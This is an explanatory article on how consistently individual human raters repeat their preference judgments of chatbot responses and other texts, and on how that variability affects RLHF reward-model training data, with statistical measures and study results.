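# Within-rater variability in human preference judgments of text and its effect on AI training data

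## What is a preference label, and how can the same rater vary?

A preference label is a recorded judgment that one text is better than another, or a score that a person gives to a single text. Companies that build AI chatbots collect many of these labels and train their models on them. The people who supply the labels are called raters (many papers say "annotators" or "labellers"). A rater might compare two chatbot answers on Monday and prefer answer A, then see the same two answers on Thursday and prefer B. Within-rater variability is the difference between one person's judgments of the same item on different occasions.

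Within-rater variability matters for AI because developers record each judgment as if it were a fact about the two texts. If a rater would prefer one text on Monday and the other on Thursday, the label in the dataset depends on which day they did the work.

### How developers use the labels

The training procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described an influential early version, which used simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The system learned from those choices what to aim for. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than absolute scores in some of the tasks.

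Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI applied the idea to text, in three steps:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses yields 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number.
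3. OpenAI trained the language model to write responses that earn high numbers from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

The third step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. In this step the reward model replaces the raters, so whatever it learned from their labels, good or bad, shapes the language model. Developers can also use a reward model more simply, by generating several responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score.

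Other developers have collected preference labels differently. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers hold their own conversations with a model and choose between two responses at each turn. They mostly let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so two people could apply different standards, and presumably one person could apply different standards on different days.

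AI models now supply some preference labels, but humans still provide them as well. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe preference-based supervision as still central to safety training, personalization and evaluation.

### What form a label takes

The simplest preference label is a choice between two responses, A and B. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that human preference datasets rarely let the rater answer that neither response is better. A rater with no preference must therefore pick one anyway, and could easily pick the other next time.

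A graded choice also records how strong the preference is. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's raters marked the response they chose as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, used a five-point scale on which raters could mark either response as much better or slightly better, or the two as "about the same".

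Developers disagree about what to do with mild preferences. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a research project on learning from human feedback, treated "slightly better" answers, around 18% of the preferences it collected, the same as firm ones. Meta discarded the near-ties and trained only on the two stronger grades. The choice is relevant to within-rater variability because raters are probably more likely to reverse a mild preference than a firm one.

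The third format is a numerical score for one response at a time, often from 1 to 7. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) rescaled these scores to between 0 and 1 and trained a reward model to predict them. Scores can also be converted into comparisons, since a rater who gives response A a 5 and response B a 4 implicitly prefers A.

The implied preference often differs from the one raters state when they see both responses together. Bansal and colleagues found that the two disagreed in 58% of 500 human comparisons, though this count includes pairs where one format gave a tie and the other a winner. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, ran a more controlled comparison, in which 33 raters from a graduate computer science course judged the same texts in both formats. A rater's two answers matched 60% of the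 time, or 88% if "no preference" counts as compatible with any answer.

The difference in format probably doesn't account for all of that gap, because the raters did the two tasks at different times and some would have changed their answers even in the same format. To isolate within-rater variability, a researcher has to repeat the same question in the same format.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

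Raters supply comparisons, but a reward model outputs scores, so developers need a rule that connects the two. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula gives A about a 73% chance of being preferred. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings used in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

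Training uses the formula to infer scores from the raters' choices. Developers adjust the reward model to make those choices probable by minimizing −log σ(r_w − r_l), averaged over all comparisons, where r_w is the score of the response the rater chose and r_l is the score of the other. Each label pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the other's, so a reversed label pushes the scores in the wrong direction.

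If the 73% is one rater's chance of choosing A on any given occasion, and the rater's answers on two occasions are independent, the chance of the same answer both times is 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. The rater would therefore reverse the label about 39% of the time, even without making a mistake.

| Score difference | Chance of choosing A | Chance of the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
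| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

A changed answer on a close call is therefore not evidence of a careless rater or a bad dataset, and we can use the rate of reversal to estimate how close the call was. Reversals are more worrying when one response is clearly better, because the formula predicts almost none in that case. Christiano and colleagues thought the formula allowed for too few mistakes, since people make some however obvious the answer is. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater responds at random, which caps the probability of the better option winning at 95%.

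Close calls also seem to become more common as models improve. Meta collected over a million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023) in weekly batches, using better versions of the model over time. The share of answers such as "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose steeply because raters increasingly had to choose between two good responses.

### Variation within a rater and between raters

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for who is judging or when. Its single probability therefore combines within-rater variability with between-rater variability, meaning differences in how different people judge the same item.

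In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) use an approach from survey research and psychological testing to split the error in a label into three parts. One part is due to the item, since some items are simply hard, another to lasting traits of the rater, and the third to the circumstances of the moment. In one of their fact-checking examples, a rater without medical knowledge marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false on both passes, which reflects a stable difference between people. Another rater correctly accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects the same claim the next time. This rater's knowledge presumably didn't change, so the error must come from something temporary, and Chew and colleagues mention fatigue, distraction and hunger.

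Preferences are harder, because there may be no correct answer to measure against. Chew and colleagues therefore allow each rater a personal truth. A natural stand-in for it is the rater's usual answer, the one they would give most often if asked the same question many times. Within-rater variability is then a rater's departures from their own usual answer, and between-rater variability includes differences between raters' usual answers.

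Comparing how often raters disagree with each other and with themselves can hint at why a dataset contains disagreement. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if raters disagree with each other but each stays consistent, they probably hold different views. If they also disagree with themselves, the item may be ambiguous or difficult, or the raters may have done poor work. This is a sensible first guess, but the paper's test with 16 raters gave it little support. Experts sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, and these categories did not explain the agreement figures.

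A rater's departures from their usual answer can be random or systematic. Random departures, such as those caused by misreading a response or clicking the wrong button, add noise to the data. With enough labels, the usual answer is still the most common, but by a smaller margin. Systematic departures are worse because they favour one kind of text over another.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a simple model of how a rater's condition affects preference labels. If raters give a fraction f of the labels while in some altered condition, and that condition shifts the probability of preferring A by δ, the overall probability shifts by f × δ. With 20% of labels affected and a shift of 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

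Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are particularly worried that raters under sustained stress come to favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. If raters share the same working conditions, many of them could shift together, and the usual checks on agreement between raters would not detect it. They state clearly that this is a hypothesis, and they have no direct evidence that it has happened to the people who supply preference labels.

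### The rater's state

A rater's state is their temporary condition while judging. Several parts of it come up repeatedly in the research:

- **Mood** is a lasting, diffuse good or bad feeling that is not about the text being judged. A rater may bring it from home and keep it for the whole session.
- **Emotion** is a shorter reaction to something in particular. Irritation at a condescending answer is an emotion, and arguably a legitimate part of judging that answer. The same irritation becomes a problem when it colours the next comparison.
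- **Arousal** is how activated or calm a person is, whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. Anger and excitement are both high in arousal, boredom and contentment both low.
- **Fatigue** is the decline in a person's ability or willingness to keep making an effort after a long stretch of work.
- **Attention** is how much of the rater's concentration is on the texts. It can lapse in a rater who is not tired at all, for example because of a noisy room.

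These causes overlap in practice, since a tired rater is usually less attentive too. Any of them could produce either random variation or a systematic shift. A tired rater who skims might choose more or less at random, or might start to favour the shorter response. Only the second habit would bias the reward model towards shorter responses.

### Why ordinary datasets hide the variation

Preference datasets often contain several labels for the same item, but from different people. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five raters judge each of about 40,000 items, drawing on more than 6,400 raters in all. For each item, they averaged the three labels closest to each other. This is a reasonable way to get a clean label, but it doesn't measure whether any of those raters would give the same label again. Each rater also sees very little of the data.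 In two other datasets examined in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), the average rater labelled about 225 examples in one and 75 in the other.

Suppose 73% of the labels for a pair of responses favour A. This could happen because 73% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, or because every rater chooses A 73% of the time. In either case, two different raters would agree 61% of the time. We can distinguish the cases only by asking the same raters again, since they would always repeat their choice in the first case but would repeat it 61% of the time in the second. For the same reason, we cannot infer how consistent any one contractor was from the 72.6% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues report between their contractors.

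The surviving records don't help much either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that datasets often include timestamps, but do not reliably include rater identities and usually have nothing on breaks, workload or what else the rater had just read. Researchers also rarely report how often raters agree with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that did, though many of the others had no reason to.

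A person who judges the same text more than once may give different answers. In an extreme case, Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who had scored an identical exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a more ordinary case, in which ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time.

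## How is a rater's agreement with themselves measured?

The simplest measure of within-rater variability is raw self-agreement, the share of repeated items on which a rater gives the same answer twice. A rater who compares 50 pairs of responses twice and picks the same response both times for 37 of them has a self-agreement of 74%.

On a graded scale, a rater may prefer the same text both times but change their answer from "much better" to "slightly better", and the agreement rate depends on how this is counted. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* counts it as agreement, so its 68.0% figure would probably be lower if the grade had to match as well.

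Screen position can also distort the count. If the researcher shuffles which response appears as A, a rater who likes the same response both times may click A on Monday and B on Thursday. The researcher therefore has to compare the chosen responses and ignore the letters. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, a study of preferences for written and spoken responses, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) found near-zero agreement between raters when they used the raw letters. They attribute this to the shuffled order, because two raters who liked the same response could have recorded opposite letters.

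### Correcting for chance

Some matches happen by luck. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed self-agreement and p_e is the agreement we would expect if the two passes were unrelated, given how often the rater used each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Raw self-agreement can be high even when a rater never flags the same response twice. Suppose a rater checks 100 responses for harmful content and marks 10 as harmful, then checks the same 100 a week later and marks 10 different ones. The other 80 get the same label both times, so self-agreement is 80%. But two passes that each mark 10% of responses as harmful would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11.

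The same raw self-agreement can therefore go with very different kappas, depending on how unevenly the rater uses the labels.

| Share of labels in the larger class | Chance agreement | Kappa if self-agreement is 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.40 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.02 |

The 16 raters in the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues agreed with themselves 74.2% of the time, but their average kappa was only 0.23. The two measures also ranked tasks differently. Raw agreement was highest for judging whether a phrase refers to something, but kappa was higher for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

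Kappa adds less for ordinary preference comparisons. If the researcher assigns the letters at random, each is chosen about half the time, so chance agreement is close to 50% and kappa is roughly twice the self-agreement, minus one. A self-agreement of 68% gives a kappa of about 0.36.

### Repeated scores

Exact matches are too strict a test for numerical scores, since a 5 followed by a 6 is a much smaller change than a 1 followed by a 7. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. For one rater scoring the same items repeatedly, it is:

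ICC = σ²_items / (σ²_items + σ²_within)

Variance, written σ², is the average squared distance from the mean. The first term is the variance of the rater's long-run average scores across items, and σ²_within is the variance of their repeated scores for the same item. An ICC of 0.80 means that 80% of the total variance comes from differences between items.

The standard error of measurement expresses the same inconsistency in points on the scale:

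SEM = σ_within = SD × √(1 − ICC)

where SD is the standard deviation of all the scores. If a rater's scores on a 7-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 and an ICC of 0.80, the SEM is about 0.67 points. Two scores for the same response both contain this error, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.67, or 0.95. A one-point change is unremarkable for this rater.

The ICC and the SEM are both worth reporting because the ICC depends on which items the rater sees. If the same rater scores a batch of more similar responses, so that the standard deviation of the scores falls to 1.0, the ICC drops to 0.55 even though the SEM is unchanged. A falling ICC might therefore mean only that the models being compared have become closer in quality.

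A plain correlation between the two passes also fails to detect uniform shifts in scores. If a rater scores everything one point lower on Thursday, the correlation is still 1. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, separates relative error, which changes the ranking of the items, from absolute error, which also includes shifts that move all the scores together. The Thursday shift is harmless if the rater scores responses A and B on the same day, but it could reverse the implied preference if they score A on Monday and B on Thursday.

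### From self-agreement to the usual answer

Self-agreement isn't the same as the chance that a rater gives their usual answer. Call that chance p, and suppose the rater answers independently each time. The two answers match if both are the usual one, with probability p², or if neither is, with probability (1 − p)²:

self-agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives:

p = ½ × (1 + √(2 × self-agreement − 1))

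If p is the probability that a rater gives their usual answer, a self-agreement of 68% implies p = 0.80, and 74.2% implies p of about 0.85. A rater with 68% self-agreement reverses 32% of their labels on the second pass but departs from their usual answer only 20% of the time. The reversal rate is higher because a departure on either pass can cause a reversal.

Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, derives an equivalent result for people choosing between gambles. If e is the chance of an error, the chance of a correct answer followed by an error is e(1 − e), and the reverse order is equally likely. The total reversal rate is therefore 2e(1 − e), which is 32% when e is 0.20.

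The estimate of p is imprecise because the sample is small. The 68.0% comes from 51 matches in 75 comparisons, so its 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points, which puts p between about 0.69 and 0.88. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 75 comparisons came from only ten people.

The conversion also makes several assumptions, and real data are likely to violate all of them to some extent.

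**The calculation assumes only two possible answers.** With k options, and departures from the rater's usual answer spread evenly over the other k − 1, self-agreement becomes p² + (1 − p)²/(k − 1). The difference is small here. If all the tasks used by Abercrombie and colleagues had three labels (two of the four did), their self-agreement of 74.2% would imply a p of 0.86 instead of 0.85. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* allowed raters to answer "about the same", but all 75 of the original answers in its repeat test favoured one side, so the test doesn't show how stable ties are.

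**All items are equally hard.** This assumption matters more. Suppose a rater always gives the same answer on 36% of the items and picks between the two answers at random on the rest. Self-agreement is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5, or 68%, the same as before, but the average p is now 0.68 instead of 0.80. These are the two extremes, so a self-agreement of 68% means that the average p is between 0.68 and 0.80. Items almost certainly vary in difficulty, since raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their firm preferences more often than their mild ones.

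**The rater doesn't remember the first answer.** If a rater recalls and repeats a share m of their earlier answers, self-agreement rises from s to m + (1 − m)s. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* (Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli, 2023) cites an estimate by Schwarz and colleagues that 17% of participants reproduced an earlier answer from memory within one questionnaire. If m were 17% in a preference test with 68% self-agreement, s would be 61% and p would fall to 0.74.

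One assumption is that the rater's usual answer stays the same. Birnbaum gives a made-up example of a person who faces the same choice twice in each of 20 blocks of questions. They choose A both times in the first eight blocks and B both times in the other twelve. If their answers were independent, with a 60% chance of choosing B each time, the two answers would be expected to differ in 48% of blocks, but they never do. The person makes no errors but changes their mind after the eighth block. A researcher who compared only the first block with the last would find no agreement.

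We can check for this kind of change by counting reversals in each direction. Random errors should produce about as many switches from A to B as from B to A. In another of Birnbaum's examples, 25 answers out of 100 switch one way and 5 switch the other, an imbalance that independent errors can't explain. For preference labels, the researcher could sort the responses by a feature such as length and see whether the rater chose the shorter ones more often on the second pass.

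### How much can two raters agree?

Within-rater variability limits agreement between people. If two raters have the same usual answer to every item and each gives it with probability p = 0.80, both will give the usual answer 64% of the time and both will depart from it 4% of the time, so they will agree on only 68% of items despite having no difference of opinion.

If we know how often the raters agree with themselves, we can estimate how often their usual answers really differ. With equally consistent raters and two options:

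share of items with different usual answers = (self-agreement − inter-rater agreement) / (2 × self-agreement − 1)

For example, a self-agreement of 68% and an inter-rater agreement of 61% imply that two raters' usual answers differ on about 20% of items, even though their recorded answers differ on 39%.

The same logic applies to scores, where a rater's correlation with themselves limits their correlation with others. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports that people rating unfamiliar faces on gender had a correlation of 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and 0.79 with other people's. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. Dividing the between-rater correlation by the within-rater one roughly corrects for inconsistency and gives 0.91 for gender and 0.60 for dominance. Inconsistency therefore explains part of the low agreement on dominance, but people also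 disagree about which faces look dominant. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) found a smaller gap for judgments of photographs than the one for dominance, with an average correlation of 0.788 within raters and 0.673 between them. The within-rater figure came from five people who each judged 60 images twice.

### Splitting the variance into parts

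Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, goes further by splitting the variance in scores by cause. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) gives a clear example. In the study, 95 women, mostly psychology students, rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 faces on a 7-point scale, then repeated all the ratings a week later. Half of the women rated according to their own taste, and the last column of the table gives their results for the artworks.

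| Part of the variance | Example | Data needed to measure it | Share for artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Everyone scores one item highly | Several raters score the same items | 15.9% |
| Rater | One person scores everything low | Each rater scores many of the same items | 13.2% |
| Rater-by-item | One person consistently likes an item that others don't | Each rater scores the same items at least twice | 46.5% |
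| Occasion | Everyone scores lower in the second session | The whole group returns for another session | 0.4% |
| Rater-by-occasion | One person is harsher in the second session | Each rater scores many items in each session | 1.2% |
| Item-by-occasion | Everyone likes one item more the second time | Several raters score the same items in each session | 0.2% |
| Residual | One person changes their score for one item | Whatever the other parts leave over | 22.6% |

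We can calculate the expected correlations from these shares. Two scores from the same rater have the item and rater-by-item parts in common, so the correlation between a rater's two sessions should be about 62.4 / (62.4 + 22.6), or 0.73. Leder and colleagues measured an average of 0.71. Two different raters share only the item part, so their correlation should be about 0.19, and the measured values were 0.19 to 0.21. Without the second session, Leder and colleagues could not have separated the large rater-by-item part from the residual, and stable personal taste would have looked like noise.

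Many studies of essay scoring do not separate a rater's usual strictness from their strictness on a particular day. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) separates the effects of students, tasks and raters, but not of occasions. If a human rater was unusually strict on the day of scoring, the estimate of their normal strictness would include the difference. The three-way interaction of student, task and rater also includes all unexplained error. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) explains, for a larger design, that one score per combination is not enough to separate the highest-order interaction from pure error.

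The residual in the table has the same problem. It combines slips, such as moving a slider too far, with real changes in how the rater felt about that item in that session. Separating the two would require the rater to score the item more than once within each session.

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a related breakdown. They use "level noise" for differences in how severe people are on average, and "pattern noise" for people's particular reactions to particular cases. Pattern noise has a stable part and a temporary part, which they call "occasion noise". Occasion noise corresponds roughly to the rater-by-occasion part plus the residual in the table above. The book is mainly about professional judgments, such as criminal sentences, where two people ought to reach the same answer. With preferences, a stable difference between two raters may just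 be a difference in taste, so occasion noise is the hardest part to justify.

The 1.2% captures only a rater becoming harsher or more generous about everything, so a rater's state may matter more than that figure suggests. Such a shift would largely cancel out in a comparison between two responses. If a tired rater starts to prefer short responses, some scores go up and others go down, and most of the effect ends up in the residual. To find it, the researcher would have to record the rater's state and test whether it predicts which items get higher scores.

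### How long should the gap be?

If the second judgment comes too soon, raters may remember their first answer and repeat it to save effort or appear consistent. Pombo and colleagues measured the effect of memory on beauty ratings. Participants rated 75 images, each shown with a short name such as Rose or Fred. They then rated the images again and, in a separate block, rated them from the names alone. The ratings from names show how much participants can rely on memory without seeing the image. Pombo and colleagues treated each repeat rating as a weighted mix of memory and fresh impression, then subtracted the contribution of memory.

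Across their experiments, memory had a large effect when people rated a single item repeatedly, but with nine or more items it distorted the variance by only about 10%. The number of other items between repeat ratings seems to matter, as well as the time between them. It's unclear whether nine items would be enough to limit the effect of memory for chatbot responses. Broukhim and colleagues' participants spent an average of 79 seconds on each text comparison, and people may remember a choice more easily if they have worked out reasons for it.

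Waiting longer before repeating a task gives opinions time to change. Abercrombie and colleagues found two papers that tested the interval directly, and in both, consistency fell as the gap grew. Li and colleagues (2010) had people match words between translated sentences and repeat the task after one week, two weeks and a month. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) repeated ratings after gaps of a few minutes to a few days. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, describe the same pattern for choices between gambles, with people reversing fewer preferences when two blocks of choices are close together in time.

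Forgetting and changes of mind could both produce this pattern. Birnbaum and Wan recommend asking each question twice within a session, with many other questions in between, and repeating this in several sessions. They attribute reversals within a session to random error, and use the additional reversals between sessions to estimate how often preferences changed. This relies on people not changing their minds within a session and not remembering their earlier answers, so it is a useful approximation at best.

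The right gap also depends on what the researcher wants to know. A repeat after 20 minutes catches misreadings and wrong clicks, but it would miss most of the variation that mood causes, because the rater is probably in much the same mood as before. To measure that variation, researchers should collect the second judgment on a different day. The gaps of three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and two weeks in Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment both seem reasonable, although neither team compared different gaps. At a minimum, researchers should report the gap. Of the 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed, 15 didn't give enough information to work it out.

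### Reliable averages from unreliable raters

Some papers on preference data report very high reliability even though no rater answered the same question twice. For example, *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied where people prefer advertisements to appear in a chatbot's response. It reports a split-half reliability for overall preference of 0.975 when the advertisement was labelled as sponsored and 0.966 when it was not.

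One study measured split-half reliability by randomly dividing 258 conversations into two halves. In each half, it used a version of the Bradley–Terry model to estimate a score for each of four positions, from the start of the response to the end. It then correlated the four scores from one half with the four from the other, applied a standard correction for using only half of the data, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

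The high numbers mean that the average preference for each position hardly depends on which conversations are included. Each half contains 774 comparisons per condition, and each position appears in 387 of them, so the share won by a position has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points even if individual raters are very inconsistent. The 12 raters could reverse a large share of their answers a week later with little change in the averages.

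Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, give the Spearman–Brown formula for how reliability grows when we average k ratings:

ICC(k) = k × ICC(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1))

Here ICC(1) is the reliability of a single rating. In a dataset of word similarity, reliability rises from 0.59 for one rating to 0.95 for the average of 13. The increase can be larger. Leder and colleagues' artwork ratings had a group-level reliability of 0.92, although the correlation between individuals was only about 0.2. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports a split-half reliability of 0.976 for average image ratings from people whose individual ratings had an average correlation of 0.40.

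Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting the reliability of both a single rating and the average of several ratings, and Broukhim and colleagues do so. They had 94 people score pairs of responses to 100 prompts on a hidden scale from 1 to 100, with about nine ratings per response. For audio, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.81 for the average and 0.31 for a single rater. For text, it was 0.74 and 0.24.

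Each participant saw a prompt only once, so the low single-rater ICC for text (0.24) could reflect stable differences in taste between raters and doesn't show that individual raters were inconsistent.

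## How often do raters change their answer to the same text?

When people judge the same texts again after days or weeks, they typically change between a quarter and a third of their answers. This estimate comes from a handful of small studies, only two of which used preference labels for chatbot responses. In the others, people compared translations, identified offensive language or rated the sentiment of words, which may be easier or harder to do consistently than judging chatbot responses.

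### Comparing two responses

The most relevant figure comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where ten of the participants repeated their comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and agreed with those choices 68.0% of the time. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and had them compare answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. For each question, the same model wrote one answer with access to the participant's personal memories and one without.

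Participants repeated 34 of 46 "much better" choices (73.9%) and 17 of 29 "slightly better" choices (58.6%). We would expect "much better" choices to be more stable, but this sample is too small to show that they are. If both were equally stable, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in six. The researchers nevertheless dropped the "slightly better" choices when they trained and tested their reward model, which left 291 comparisons. This probably made the labels more reliable, but participants had also changed about a quarter of their "much better" choices.

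The 58.6% compares with about 41% expected by chance. The chance rate is below 50% because participants could also answer "about the same", which they did in 18% of the main dataset. It is how often someone would favour the original side if they answered at random on the second occasion, using each answer as often as participants did overall.

A move from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a change here, though it is much smaller than a switch to the other response. The researchers don't report how many of the 24 changed answers were switches. Without a tie option, some participants would presumably have picked the same response again, and self-agreement would have been higher.

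It's hard to say whether raters would agree with themselves more or less often in an ordinary preference dataset. For each participant, the researchers used a language model to pick 15 pairs out of 100, favouring those where the memories had made a large difference to the answer. Ordinary datasets contain more pairs of similar responses, which could lower self-agreement. But these participants were judging answers to their own questions, and after three days some may no longer have needed the answer. Raters who judge answers to strangers' questions don't have this reason to change their minds.

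*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) used a longer gap between ratings and compared three label formats. Fifteen professional raters worked in three groups of five. One group chose between two responses, another used a five-point scale, and the third used Du's own method, setting one slider for how much they supported a response and another for how much they opposed it. Whatever remained of 100% counted as hesitation. Each group labelled the same 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, and the raters repeated 10% of their examples after a week.

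| Format | Self-agreement after one week | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two responses | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Five-point scale | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Support and opposition sliders | 0.84 | 0.08 |

The 0.73 for simple choices is plausible, but the evidence that sliders do better is weak. Different raters used each format, so the slider group may simply have been more careful. If the standard deviations describe differences between raters, the 0.11 gap between sliders and simple choices has a standard error of about 0.06.

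Du also doesn't define self-agreement. It is easy to tell whether two choices match, but a rater will rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice, so Du must have used some rule for how close two positions had to be to count as agreement. A lenient rule would raise the sliders' self-agreement. Du is the study's only author and was testing a method he designed, so an independent replication would be valuable.

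Machine translation researchers collected repeated comparisons before chatbots were widespread. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) trained reward models on human judgments of translations. Fourteen university students compared 400 pairs of translations and saw 100 of the pairs twice. They could also choose "no preference". Another 16 students scored the same translations one at a time on a five-point scale.

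Kreutzer and colleagues measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, it corrects for chance agreement, but it also accounts for how far apart two scores are. Average within-rater alpha was 0.51 for comparisons and 0.40 for scores. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), so it is unclear from this study which format is more consistent. On average, the students found comparisons slightly easier, but they said it was hard to choose between translations that were similar or similarly bad.

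Some students were much more consistent than others, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 in both formats. The more consistent students also agreed more with each other. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the five most consistent of the 14 students who made comparisons, alpha between raters rose from 0.24 to 0.39. They chose the cutoff after looking at the data, so the real improvement may be smaller.

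Explicit rules may also make raters more consistent. In *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024), raters compared two sets of cause-and-effect relationships from a text and agreed with themselves 90.5% of the time. Their guidelines included preferring wording close to the original text and avoiding concepts the text did not mention, so the task was partly a matter of checking against the text. Rules cannot replace judgment in the same way when a developer wants to know which answer people would rather receive.

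### Classifying and scoring texts

Abercrombie and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence from outside preference labelling. They asked crowdworkers to label 50 items from each of four existing datasets, and to label the same items again two weeks later. Thirty people started the first task, and 16 completed both rounds for all four datasets.

| Task | Possible labels | Self-agreement | Inter-rater agreement |
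|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Offensive, not offensive | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | Positive, negative, objective | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Follows, contradicts, neither | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | Refers, doesn't refer | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Overall | | 74.2% | 66.7% |

The researchers selected items on which the original raters had disagreed. These items are probably harder than average, so self-agreement on a full dataset would likely be higher. However, Abercrombie and colleagues note that an earlier hate speech study with a similar gap and the same recruitment website found almost the same rate, 74.5%.

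Of the four tasks, raters agreed with themselves least on sentiment and most on the linguistic task about reference. These results don't fit the researchers' prediction that self-agreement would be higher on the two social tasks, offensive language and sentiment, than on the two linguistic ones. They had reasoned that people hold stable personal views about social questions.

All 16 crowdworkers were inconsistent, with individual self-agreement ranging from 67.5% to 81.5% and a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. Each person repeated 200 items, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points even if everyone were equally consistent. The students who judged translations varied far more from person to person. The crowdworkers may have varied less because they were unusually conscientious, since they all had perfect approval ratings on Prolific and came back for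 every task. The 14 who dropped out may have been less consistent.

To test whether the two kinds of agreement together reveal why people disagree, Abercrombie and colleagues placed each item in one of four groups:

| | Low inter-rater agreement | High inter-rater agreement |
|---|---|---|
| High self-agreement | Raters hold different views (14.5% of items) | The item is straightforward (40.0%) |
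| Low self-agreement | The item is ambiguous or difficult, or the work is poor (36.5%) | Raters make systematic errors or their values have changed (9.0%) |

The experts' categories of subjective, ambiguous and straightforward items did not predict self-agreement rates (p = 0.26), but this isn't strong evidence against a link, because the categories were unreliable. Kappa between the two experts was 0.47 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for reference. Each item's self-agreement rate is also imprecise, because it comes from only 16 people. Its standard error is about 11 percentage points, compared with a standard deviation of 16 points across all items, so many items could have ended up in the wrong group by chance. For now, we can't conclude from an item's low self-agreement that its wording is ambiguous.

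Selecting items because raters disagreed on them can cause a subtler problem when the same people label them both times. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three people scored how subjective texts were, from 0 to 100. Four months later, two of them rescored 250 of the texts. Their new scores correlated with their own earlier ones at 0.58 and 0.42. The raters recognized some of the texts but said they did not remember their earlier scores.

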